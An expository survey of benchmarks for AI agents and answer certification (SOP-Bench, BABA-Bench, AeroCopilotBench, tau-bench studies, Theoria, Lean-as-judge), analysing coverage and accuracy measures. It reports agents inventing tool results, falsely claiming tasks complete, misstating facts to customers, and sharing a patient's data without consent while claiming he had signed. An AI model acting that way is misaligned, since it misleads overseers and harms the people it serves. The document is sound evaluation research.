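In the first version of SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues set two kinds of agent 1,811 tasks from ten jobs. For each job they counted the tasks (n), the tasks the agent marked as complete (n_c) and the tasks it completed correctly (n_a). They define three rates:

- Execution completion rate: n_c / n
- Conditional task success rate: n_a / n_c
- Task success rate: n_a / n

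If we treat the agent's own completion mark as the checker, these figures are coverage, conditional accuracy and joint accuracy. The mark means little, because one of the two agents marked all its aircraft inspections complete but got 1% of them right.

The conditional rate doesn't account for how the agent reached its answer, so mistakes along the way don't lower it if the final answer matches the key. The logs contain skipped steps and invented tool results. In a content-moderation job, for example, the agent made up a user's trust score between 0 and 100 when the tool that calculates it failed. In a video-classification job, each task needed five of the 25 available tools, and the agent called at least one wrong tool in every run.

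### Half of the expected tools

Schabert and Peters added a check on the procedure itself. They used 13 jobs from a later release of SOP-Bench and ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B. Each model attempted each task twice, once with the whole procedure in the prompt and once with a server that released each step only after the model had reported on the previous one. The wording of the procedure was the same both times.

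In Schabert and Peters' check, a run passes if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. They chose this loose threshold because some procedures branch or end early, so a correct run may not need every tool.

Branching also makes it hard to say which tools to expect. For two jobs, the expected tools were those used in most of the correct runs with the full prompt, so both methods were judged against a standard taken from one of them. This probably favoured the full prompt. With those two jobs left out, step-by-step delivery raised Ministral's joint accuracy by 8.8 points instead of 6.5, and DeepSeek's by 5.0 instead of 0.4.

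The job of vetting business customers had 90 tasks. With the full prompt, the four models gave 259 correct verdicts in 360 attempts, but 112 of these came from runs that failed the tool check. Such runs produced between 31% and 49% of each model's correct verdicts. When the models were given one step at a time, only 3 of their 178 correct verdicts came from runs that failed the check. Joint accuracy, which counts only correct verdicts from runs that passed, rose from 41% to 49%. Raw accuracy fell from 72% to 49%, because the models gave 109 fewer correct verdicts in failed runs and only 28 more in runs that passed. An office that cared only about correct verdicts would have done better with the full prompt, despite the shortcuts.

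This job is the extreme case. Across the 12 jobs in the main analysis, off-route answers made up between 2.4% and 6.8% of correct answers with the full prompt, depending on the model. The analysis excludes the thirteenth job, video annotation, because it branches too widely for the threshold to work. Step-by-step delivery cut off-route answers to 0.2% or 0.3% of all trials. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that part of this drop follows from the design, because the server withholds each step until the model reports on the previous one.

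### Three scores, three verdicts

The main score that Schabert and Peters report, "grounded" success, is joint accuracy, although they describe it as conditional. An appendix splits it into its two factors:

| Model | Procedure | Coverage (C) | Conditional accuracy (Q) | Joint accuracy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | Full prompt | 75.9% | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Ministral | Step by step | 94.7% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
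| DeepSeek | Full prompt | 86.5% | 90.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek | Step by step | 97.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% |
| GLM | Full prompt | 92.0% | 92.2% | 84.8% |
| GLM | Step by step | 98.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| Kimi | Full prompt | 94.5% | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| Kimi | Step by step | 98.7% | 84.9% | 83.8% |

With a true conditional score, step-by-step delivery would have appeared to lower every model's score by 5.6 to 9.6 points. On joint accuracy, it clearly helps Ministral, slightly hurts GLM and makes no statistically significant difference to the other two. On raw accuracy, the three larger models lose 2.5 to 4.7 points, and Ministral's gain of 2.3 points could be noise.

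Schabert and Peters attribute the fall in conditional accuracy to a change in which runs count. Step-by-step delivery adds runs that the model would otherwise have abandoned or cut short, and these tend to be hard cases. Their figures allow a rough test. With the full prompt, only 23% of DeepSeek's off-route runs were right. If the runs that joined the route had kept that accuracy, DeepSeek's conditional accuracy would have fallen from 90.8% to about 83%. The actual figure was 81.3%. By the same calculation, the added runs account for all of Ministral's fall, about half of GLM's and about a third of Kimi's.

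The rest is probably a real loss from seeing only one step at a time. Joint accuracy fell most in jobs with branching decisions, where looking ahead helps. In video classification, it fell by an average of 21.6 points. It rose most where models had been skipping the procedure. In detecting fake web traffic, Ministral's joint accuracy rose from 6% to 64% and DeepSeek's from 9% to 68%. Running the procedure step by step also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

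The step records also helped to repair a faulty procedure. In pilot runs of a customer-service job, the step-by-step agents were 14 points behind because the instructions had them check whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Another agent read the records of the failed steps and swapped the two checks, which cut the gap to 4 points. But such repairs may have biased the comparison, because they drew only on step-by-step records and the pilot used the same tasks as the final evaluation.

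### A clearer procedure makes shortcuts easier

All of these runs used procedures that Schabert and Peters had rewritten. The new versions mark each instruction with words such as MUST or SHOULD, name the tool and parameters for each step, and spell out decision thresholds and unusual cases. A separate study tested DeepSeek V3.2 with either the original or the rewritten procedures in its prompt. Rewriting raised its raw success rate by 21.8 points, from 60.8% to 82.6%, but its joint rate by only 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 78.4%.

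The other 4 points came from answers that DeepSeek reached without following the procedure. The share of correct answers reached this way rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, presumably because a text that states every threshold often lets a model infer the result without calling the tools. Testing the new wording on raw accuracy alone would have overstated its benefit by more than a fifth.

### Moving the threshold

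Joint accuracy hardly depends on setting the passing mark at one half. With the full prompt, Kimi's joint accuracy is 86.0% if a run must call at least 30% of the expected tools, 85.5% at half and 85.4% at 70%. Kimi's correct runs evidently tend to call either most of the expected tools or very few.

The result on following the procedure depends more on the pass mark, the share of expected tools a run must call. Step-by-step delivery makes all four models follow the procedure more often at any mark from 30% to 70%. But if a run must call every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowers GLM's pass rate from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%. About 15% of these two models' runs called at least half of the tools but not all of them under step-by-step delivery, compared with about 5% with the full prompt.

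Nobody can yet say which score is right, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task requires. Schabert and Peters tried deriving such a list from correct runs with the full prompt, and then from correct runs with step-by-step delivery. Each method looked better under the list derived from its own runs, by a similar margin. They could build a list independent of both methods for only two of the 12 jobs. They conclude that the drop in off-route answers is robust for Ministral, but that for the larger models it depends on the measure.

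Even the strictest threshold would compare only the names of tools. In the original SOP-Bench experiments, one agent called all four required tools in 66.9% of its content-moderation tasks, yet 79.3% of its tool calls failed and it marked no task as complete. The runs that called all four tools would pass at any threshold. Failed calls were rarer in the later study, at 1% to 3% of tool calls.

### Checking each action as it happens

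*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) checks much more than names. The agents it tests act as patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has already recommended. In one case, a woman's walking frame is broken beyond repair, and the agent has to find out who pays for a new one, get a prescription and arrange delivery. The benchmark has 47 such cases, which expert advocates helped build from real, anonymised ones.

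The agent writes to clinics, insurers and suppliers in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into items on a fixed menu, and a rule engine determines what happens. A run gets a strict pass if it meets four conditions:

- It reaches every required outcome.
- The agent has permission each time it takes a protected action, such as sending a patient's records to a clinic.
- Every fact that the agent uses comes from a source it has already confirmed.
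- The agent takes no action that the case prohibits.

The grading uses no judge model. The translator could still make mistakes, and Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on the evaluated runs. Before admitting a case, they used software to confirm that at least one route meets all four conditions, so a strict pass is always possible.

Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in only 66.0%, but both got a strict pass in 52.5%. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes and tied for seventh on strict passes. The confidence intervals are wide, and the best strict-pass rate is not significantly higher than the next five, so the order of the top models on strict passes is uncertain.

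These invalid routes differ from the shortcuts in the customer-vetting job. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for valid ones. Harder cases explain much of that difference, but when the same model attempted the same case, the invalid run was still 6 steps longer on average. Agents usually broke rules while doing the work, often early on. In successful runs with a missing permission, the first lapse came a median of 42% of the way through.

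The agents had access to the rule through a general guide to obtaining consent, which they opened in 76% of runs. On average within each model, 29% of the runs in which agents opened the guide still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of the runs in which they did not.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route in advance. Strict passes rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2, so both could follow a valid route when they didn't have to find one. Less reasoning harmed compliance more than results. At its lowest reasoning setting, Muse Spark reached the outcomes in 44.0% of runs, down from 52.5%, but strict passes fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. The valid share of its successes dropped from 84% to 39%.

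The results also cast doubt on completion marks like those in SOP-Bench. Reviewers who didn't know the grades read the agents' closing summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete. Required outcomes were still missing in 233 of those runs (32%).

### Valid successes and successful valid runs

Of the 921 successful runs in BABA-Bench, 667 (72%) were valid. This is J / A, the share of successes that stayed on the route. Conditional accuracy is the share of valid runs that succeeded. It can't be calculated from the totals for successful runs alone, because some of the 1,053 unsuccessful runs also broke rules. It would be 39% if none of them had and 100% if all of them had.

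The two shares can be very far apart. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, tested 12 models on 73 emergencies in a simulated cockpit, such as restarting an engine in flight. Each task has goals for the final state of the aircraft and safety rules for the whole run, both taken from the manufacturer's handbook. An agent can't undo a violation by correcting the setting later. With three attempts per task, the results for all models together are:

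| | All goals met | Some goal unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety violation | 1,024 | 1,308 | 2,332 |
| Safety violation | 20 | 276 | 296 |
| Total | 1,044 | 1,584 | 2,628 |

Three runs in five left the emergency procedure unfinished. Of the runs that met every goal, 98% were safe, but only 44% of the safe runs met every goal. An airline that saw only the 98% figure might think the agents were nearly ready to assist a pilot.

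Yuan and colleagues report the share of each model's runs that fall in the top right cell, which they call "safe but incomplete". The share ranges from 24.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, the most successful model, to 67.6% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen model broke no safety rule in 79.9% of its runs but succeeded in only 12.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best safety record, with no violations in 99.5% of runs, but failed in about four runs out of ten. An agent that ended every exercise immediately would break no prohibitions but would never start the engine.

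In 1,068 of the 1,604 failed runs, the agent achieved all the critical goals, such as a running engine, but left some other required setting wrong. The models had to rely on their own knowledge because Yuan and colleagues gave them neither the handbook procedures nor a checklist. But missing knowledge can't fully explain the failures, because for 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from failed runs were steps that the same model had carried out in another attempt at the same task.

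The 98% also depends on which requirements the benchmark counts as part of the route. Yuan and colleagues treat a forgotten switch as an unmet goal, which makes the run incomplete rather than non-compliant. Schabert and Peters would have counted a forgotten tool call against compliance. If Yuan and colleagues had treated every required setting as a rule, many runs would have moved out of the safe row, and coverage would have been much lower. Coverage figures from two agent benchmarks are therefore hard to compare without knowing which requirements each one treats as rules and which as goals.

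### Finding violations in successful conversations

Two other studies went back over a widely used kind of test in which an agent serves a simulated airline, shop or phone customer. The original tests, tau-bench and its successor tau²-bench, mainly compare the final database with the correct one. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks and had GPT-5 judge each full transcript. A success counted only if the agent met six further conditions:

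- Its actions complied with company policy.
- It described that policy correctly.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported tool results accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The share of successes that failed at least one condition ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 in both domains to 76% in retail and 78% in the airline tasks for Mistral-Large-3. The extra conditions also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on ordinary success but lost by 16% to 27% on the stricter score. When models had to succeed in all four attempts at a task, GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 24% in retail and from 44% to 18% in the airline tasks, and neither of the other models scored above 6% in either domain.

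GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the tested models, so its low share calls for some caution. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that most of the flags were right, but it doesn't show whether the judge missed violations in GPT-5's own transcripts or the others.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a series of language model calls to extract rules from the agent's instructions, predict a suitable plan and check the transcript against both. They applied it to 424 transcripts from tau²-bench. Of 58 transcripts in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

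### Whether the broken rules matter

One objection is that many of these rules are formalities, and it applies most strongly to the AgentPex figure. The instructions tell the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, but few customers would notice if it did. Claude broke this rule 449 times, or 62% of its 723 violations. It did so in 128 of its 140 transcripts, so this rule alone could account for nearly all of the 48 flagged successes.

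Other violations flagged by AgentPex are arguable. One agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but broke a rule against subjective comments by telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense". It also lost marks for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a step that a language model had included in its predicted plan for the task. In 11 instances Claude did a sum itself instead of calling the calculator, and it got the sum right in the published example. Sharma and colleagues ask whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug, and suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from advice. They also warn that one mistake can be counted several times when extracted rules overlap.

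The violations Cao and colleagues counted vary in severity but are more serious overall. In the airline tasks, only 24% to 35% of each model's violations were actions or decisions that broke policy. Many of the rest were false or incomplete statements, which can do real harm. One agent saw that a customer had a regular membership but told a human colleague she was a Gold member, which could have got her compensation she wasn't due. Another told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m. Another flagged statement was only incomplete, because it said that basic economy tickets can't be changed but didn't mention that cabin upgrades are allowed.

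A few flags were artefacts of the test. In one conversation, an agent correctly refused several requests and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer agreed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking, and the judge flagged it for not doing so. If the agent had made the booking, tau-bench would have marked the whole run as a failure, because the answer key allowed only for refusal.

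Formalities explain far fewer of the invalid successes in BABA-Bench. Of the 254 invalid successes, 164 lacked a required permission, 126 included an action or message without proper evidence, and 88 included a prohibited action. Some runs appear in more than one group. Across all runs, 82% of the permission failures involved the patient's consent, and the largest group was exchanges of patient information without it.

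One Claude Opus 5 run included both a minor lapse and a serious one. A patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. On the consent form, the agent ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, though it had never asked him. The agent later gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic he had not authorised, and told the clinic that he had signed a consent for the evaluation.

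Even so, the rules in BABA-Bench are the designers' own model of consent, and Vasudevan and colleagues say the rules are not a substitute for the law. In seven of the hard cases, agents reached the outcomes 52 times without a single strict pass, almost always because they missed the same permission. These runs make up a fifth of all invalid successes. Either the agents share a weakness or those cases contain a requirement that a reasonable advocate might also miss. Vasudevan and colleagues have no results from human advocates that would help decide between these explanations.

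An all-or-nothing check gets harder to pass as the list of rules grows. For the airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about its messages and 36 about the order of its actions. If an agent followed each of these 104 rules 99% of the time, and violations were independent, only 35% of its runs would follow all of them. An evaluator could therefore halve coverage just by extracting more rules.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their check treats all violations as equally disqualifying, and propose weighting them by risk. AgentPex already partly accounts for severity, but its scores can still mislead. It gave OpenAI's o4-mini 80.6 out of 100 for following the required sequence of actions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.2. Claude's most common violation was sending a message and a tool call together, which o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only one of the three tested models to skip a required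 identity check before changing a customer's account, and it did so seven times.

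## Certifying answers step by step and declining the rest

In these agent benchmarks, the checker grades finished runs. A developer can also put a checker between the model and the user, release only the answers that pass, and decline the rest. Conditional accuracy is then the accuracy of the answers the user receives, and low coverage means the system often returns nothing.

### From an answer to a certificate

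*Theoria*, by Saldivar and Slivinski, describes a system of this kind with the same name. It works on ordinary written arguments, without a formal proof kernel, and a language model fills every role. A solver answers the question. A formalizer then rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far, and labels every step between states as justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. Every difference between two consecutive states needs a justification, so an assumption that a reader might miss in a paragraph shows up as a new, unsupported line.

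Judge models, each specialised in one type of justification, then audit the steps. Two other components can overturn a rejection. A "pedantry filter" dismisses objections that concern only form. A "convention lift" adds a missing premise if practitioners would assume it by default, a published source states it, and it fully answers the objection. If a rejection stands, the formalizer receives the verdict and either corrects the chain or asks the solver for a new answer, up to a limited number of attempts. The system certifies the answer if the starting state and every step pass. Otherwise it declines rather than giving the user a low-confidence version.

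A published example splits Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into 16 steps. Step 5, a computation, multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds 1. Step 7 cites the fact that every integer above 1 has a prime divisor. A judge rejected step 2 because the step shortened an assumption's label, and the pedantry filter overturned the rejection. The log still records the proof as unconditionally certified, so a certificate doesn't mean every judge accepted every step.

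To test whether the format exposes errors, Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs. GPT-5.5 caught 90 of them when it judged the proofs step by step in this format, and 79 when it read each proof as a whole. Of the 11 extra errors it caught, nine were hidden premises and two were invented citations. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular arguments and misapplied theorems. The result supports the idea behind the format, although nobody designed the errors to fool these judges.

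### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the pipeline on small open-weight models. Both creators of Theoria took part, so this is not an independent replication. In the main configuration, Qwen3-14B solved and judged, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the formalizer. The pipeline attempted each question three times. The test questions were 100 from GPQA (graduate-level science), all 30 from AIME 2025, and 100 from MATH-500 (an easier maths set). The table also includes the earlier results with frontier models, on GPQA and on a cleaned-up part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

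| Test | Models | Attempts | Solver alone (A) | Coverage (C) | Conditional accuracy (Q) | Joint accuracy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Open-weight | 300 | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% | 30.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Open-weight | 90 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% | 20.0% |
| MATH-500 | Open-weight | 300 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 85.3% |
| HLE | Frontier | 185 | 83.8% | 56.8% | 91.4% | 51.9% |
| GPQA | Frontier | 65 | 90.8% | 52.3% | 97.1% | 50.8% |

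With the open-weight models, 87.6% of the certified GPQA answers were right at 35% coverage, compared with 56.3% when the solver answered every question. On AIME, only 19 of 90 attempts were certified, and 18 of those (94.7%) were right, with a 95% interval of 77.8% to 100%.

Joint accuracy was about 31% on GPQA and 20% on AIME, far below the solver's own first-try accuracy. On GPQA, the solver gave 169 right answers and 131 wrong ones, while the pipeline certified 92 right and 13 wrong. A user of the pipeline would have received 77 fewer right answers and 118 fewer wrong ones. Joint accuracy counts only the change in right answers. It could exceed the solver's accuracy only if the repair loop corrected more wrong answers than the pipeline lost right ones.

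A stricter setting would release only answers certified without any conventions as added premises. On GPQA, this would have cut coverage to 18%. Of the 105 certified GPQA answers, 54 needed no convention, and 52 of those (96.3%) were right. The other 51 relied on at least one, and 40 of those (78.4%) were right. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the conventions caused the errors. Some conventions were harmless, such as choosing units in which the speed of light is 1, but another narrowed the scope of the question.

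A certifier with a different design shows the same trade-off. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each reasoning step into formal logic. Software then checks whether the step follows from earlier steps and from premises a language model drew from the source text or common sense. On a set of logic puzzles, 94.1% of the certified answers were right at 45.2% coverage. Joint accuracy was 42.5%, compared with a raw accuracy of 75.8%. On questions about tax law, coverage was only 15.2%. A round of repair raised coverage on the puzzles to 60.1% but lowered accuracy among certified answers to 90.1%. Certified answers rose by 14.9 percentage points and correct certified answers by 11.6, so only about 78% of the additional certified answers were right.

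### Voting on a similar budget

A simpler filter, called self-consistency or majority voting, is to ask the solver the same question several times and accept the answer only if enough attempts agree. Gupta and colleagues compared it with the pipeline on GPQA, where the answers are option letters and votes are easy to count. The pipeline wrote an average of 44,761 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 5,284 for a single solver attempt, so they used eight attempts per vote to make the totals similar.

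They counted a missing answer as disagreement and accepted only unanimous votes. Votes were unanimous on 35 of the 100 questions, matching the pipeline's 35% coverage. The unanimous answer was right on 29 of the 35, or 82.9%, compared with 87.6% for the pipeline. The 95% interval for the 4.8-point difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't establish which filter is more accurate.

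The budgets match only for the text the models write. The pipeline also reads about 72,000 tokens per question, while a solver attempt reads about 800. Counting the tokens read as well would allow 19 attempts. The strictest vote over 19 attempts was right 82.1% of the time at 28% coverage if missing answers counted as disagreement, and 85.1% at 47% coverage if they didn't. With 30 attempts, and missing answers ignored, a unanimous vote reached 92.7% at 41% coverage. That beats the pipeline on both figures, but it used 1.57 times as many tokens. When missing answers counted as disagreement, 30 attempts did no better than eight at 35% coverage.

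In the tests with frontier models, Saldivar and Slivinski compared Theoria with a single judge that read the whole solution and gave a confidence score. They tried two such judges and accepted the 105 answers each was most confident in, to match Theoria's coverage on the HLE questions. The accepted answers were correct 92.4% of the time for one judge and 93.3% for the other, compared with 91.4% for Theoria. In a separate test, they told one of the judges to abstain when uncertain. It certified 148 of the 185 answers, and 90.5% of those were correct. This gives a joint accuracy of 72.4%, about 20 percentage points above Theoria's.

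Saldivar and Slivinski accept that accuracy alone doesn't justify their pipeline. They argue that it makes different mistakes from the single judges and leaves a record people can inspect. Because the mistakes differ, it is useful to combine the pipeline with the judges. Accepting only answers that Theoria and both judges certified gave 97.0% accuracy at 36.2% coverage.

### What the declines consist of

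In the open-weight tests, a missing certificate often meant that the software had failed, though a user might take it as a sign that a judge had found a flaw in the argument. Of the 71 AIME attempts that produced no certificate, two ended in a recorded decline. The other 69 were execution errors, and in 65 of those the model's working loop had stalled. On GPQA there were 83 recorded declines and 112 execution errors.

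Many recorded declines did not involve a judge either. Gupta and colleagues examined a separate run of 100 questions that used Qwen3-14B in every role. Of the 88 attempts that ran to completion, 52 ended in an invalid proof construction without reaching a judge. In another 15, the formalizer rejected the solution before judging, so at most 21 of the 88 reached a judge. Many failures were clerical. In 117 of its 277 responses, the formalizer put a fact's label where the answer should go. This configuration was weaker than the one in the main results, so the proportions may not carry over.

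Coverage therefore depends heavily on the formalizer and the retry limits. Replacing Qwen3-14B with gpt-oss-20b as the formalizer, with the same limits, raised coverage on GPQA from 14.5% to 30.0% and conditional accuracy from 81% to 90%. Keeping Qwen3-14B but allowing more retries raised coverage to 30.5% but lowered conditional accuracy to 75.4%. These comparisons are noisy, but they suggest that two systems with equal coverage can differ considerably in how often their certified answers are correct.

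A decline is also weak evidence that the answer is wrong. *Theoria* reports 31 declines on GPQA with frontier models, and the solver had the right answer in 26 of them. The system certified all seven general physics questions but only seven of the 22 in organic chemistry, where solutions are harder to put into its format. Its 97.1% is therefore much more informative about physics than about organic chemistry.

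### Right answers on rejected chains

A certificate is supposed to vouch for the reasoning as well as the answer. To test this, Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified GPQA chains to an outside auditor, a GPT-family model much stronger than the pipeline's own judges. It saw the problem, the steps, the conclusion and any added conventions, but not the answer key. Their counts give this table:

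| | Auditor accepted the chain | Auditor rejected the chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 67 | 25 | 92 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 71 | 34 | 105 |

The auditor accepted 67.6% of the chains, although 87.6% of the answers were right. A Claude-family model audited 57 of the same chains, and the acceptance rate over the full set ranges from 61.0% to 67.6% depending on how its verdicts are combined with the first auditor's. If the approved route means a chain that the first auditor accepts, only 67 of the 300 attempts reached a right answer by that route, and joint accuracy falls from 31% to 22%.

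No person or proof kernel has checked the chains, so the auditors' verdicts are unconfirmed. The auditors also saw a shortened version that left out most of each intermediate state. Of the 34 rejections, 14 were for an incorrect step and 20 were for a missing justification, which might have been in the omitted text. If all 20 gaps came from the shortening and those chains had no other faults, the acceptance rate would be 87%, and the discrepancy would disappear.

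The verdicts also depend on the auditor. Small open-weight auditors accepted about 89% to 94% of the chains, but they agreed on which to reject barely more often than chance. The two stronger auditors gave the same verdict on 46 of the 57 chains they both audited. That makes their verdicts more credible, though a shared weakness or the same missing text could have led both to the same mistakes. The audit gives good reason to doubt that a certificate guarantees sound reasoning, but it can't establish how many chains are unsound.

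The answer key can be wrong too. Nine of Theoria's certified HLE answers differed from it. Saldivar and Slivinski report that all nine were defensible, which would raise conditional accuracy to 100%, but their own panel of four models doesn't support that figure. The panel consistently favored Theoria's answer on two and the key's on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

### When low coverage is worth accepting

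Saldivar and Slivinski recommend certification for work such as financial analysis, legal drafting and medical triage, where they consider a wrong answer worse than none. How much worse it must be for certification to be worthwhile depends on the solver. With the open-weight models, the pipeline gave up about two right answers on GPQA for every three wrong ones it avoided. That is worthwhile even if a mistake does only as much harm as a right answer does good. On MATH-500, it gave up 34 right answers to avoid six wrong ones. With frontier models, it gave up almost three right answers per avoided mistake on HLE and about five on GPQA. A better solver makes fewer mistakes to catch, so avoiding each one tends to mean giving up more right answers.

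A developer should also compare the pipeline with cheaper filters. The single judge that could abstain released 38 more right HLE answers than Theoria and five more wrong ones. On accuracy alone, Theoria is the better choice only if one mistake outweighs about 7.6 right answers. Otherwise, the case for it depends on the written chain, which an auditor might need to see which assumptions an answer relies on. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how useful the chains are.

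Theoria withholds its answers to the questions it declines so that users don't have to decide how much risk to take. But its solver was right on 58 of the 80 HLE questions that Theoria declined. If a person will work on those questions anyway, the uncertified answer could be a useful starting point, provided the person knows that it failed certification.

Low coverage is easiest to justify when expert time is scarce. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, verifies and revises mathematical solutions and can report failure. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises it was given, and human graders found more than 82% of those solutions correct. The researchers suspect that many mathematicians would accept an agent that solves fewer problems in exchange for greater accuracy,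 because they have little time to check solutions.

That accuracy did not carry over to harder questions. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and its verifier passed 212 responses. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The verifier's approval was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, but it still helped by narrowing down what to read, because the team could not have checked responses to all 700 problems.

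Even the human verdicts were sometimes uncertain. Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051 relied on "standard comparison theorems" for one important deduction. Five mathematicians graded the solution. Four accepted it, the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after debating it.

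## Proof assistants as the approved route

The mathematicians who graded Aletheia's solution could not agree on how much detail a proof needs. A proof assistant replaces that judgement with a fixed standard. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking because there are so many steps. If an evaluator accepts only such proofs, fluent writing can't affect the result. But the checker works on formal statements, so a person or a model must first translate every problem, and many attempts never get past that step.

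### What the kernel checks

All the work below uses the proof assistant Lean. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and usually build on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people review carefully. To prove a very simple statement such as 2 × 2003 − 1 = 4005, a user can write out the steps or call a tactic, a small program that looks for a proof. Either way, Lean produces a complete proof, and its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a language model can guess at proofs and the kernel should reject the bad ones.

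Lean's kernel had a bug that could have let false statements through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, cites it as one reason for caution. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe another bug, since fixed, that let at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear to succeed without an ordinary kernel check. Such cases seem to be rare. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu (2026), in *ProofGate*, rechecked 635 published proofs from two systems and all of them passed, although 11 used a shortcut that also relies on Lean's compiler being correct.

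The more important limit is that the kernel checks a proof only against a formal statement and has no access to the question the statement came from.

### Following a question through the pipeline

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used Lean to judge ordinary answers to maths questions. One question asked for the 2003rd term of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the solver's answer was 4005.

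A second language model, the formalizer, has to write a Lean statement that is true only if the answer is right. For the answer 4005, it wrote 2 × 2003 − 1 = 4005. If it writes nothing usable, the formalizer may be weak or Mathlib may lack the concepts, but neither affects whether the answer is right.

Lean then checks that the statement is well formed, for example that every symbol exists and every function receives the right kind of object. If the check fails, the formalizer wrote bad code. A statement that passes makes sense, but it may express a different claim from the one intended.

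Bourigault and colleagues then searched for a proof by running a list of standard tactics for up to 20 seconds each. If no tactic finds one, the answer may be wrong, but the tactics may also be too weak, or the translation may have turned a true claim into a false or much harder one.

Finally, the kernel checks any proof the search produces. Acceptance establishes the formal statement, while rejection leaves open whether another proof exists.

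In the example, Lean therefore confirmed a subtraction. The formalizer supplied the rule that the nth odd number is 2n − 1, and Lean did not prove it. If the solver had answered 4007 and the formalizer had wrongly used 2n + 1, Lean would also have proved 2 × 2003 + 1 = 4007.

Bourigault and colleagues ran the pipeline on 378 questions from MATH-500, after removing those that needed a diagram, asked for a proof or had answers that software couldn't compare. The solver, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each question. They grouped equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and sent the four most common for each question to a formalizer of the same size. It had four tries at each answer and one round of repairs. This is how far the answers got:

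| Furthest stage reached | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 53% |
| A statement that is not well formed | 251 | 18% |
| A well-formed statement with no proof | 271 | 19% |
| A proof that the kernel accepted | 140 | 10% |

For 71% of the answers, the pipeline stopped before testing the mathematics. Lean proved at least one answer for only 105 of the 378 questions, or 28%. Yet the solver's most common answer was right on about 91% of the questions and wrong on roughly 34. Even if all 34 were among the 273 questions without a proof, the solver would have been right on about 88% of those 273. Treating a missing proof as a sign of error would therefore have rejected mostly correct answers.

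The solver's answer of 1/16 for a product of four cosines appeared in 84% of the solutions and was correct, but the formalizer never wrote a well-formed statement of the problem. To show formally that an answer is wrong, the pipeline would have to prove the negation of the statement. It can accommodate such proofs, but the experiments did not use them, and they would also depend on an accurate formal translation of the problem.

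### When the proved answer is right

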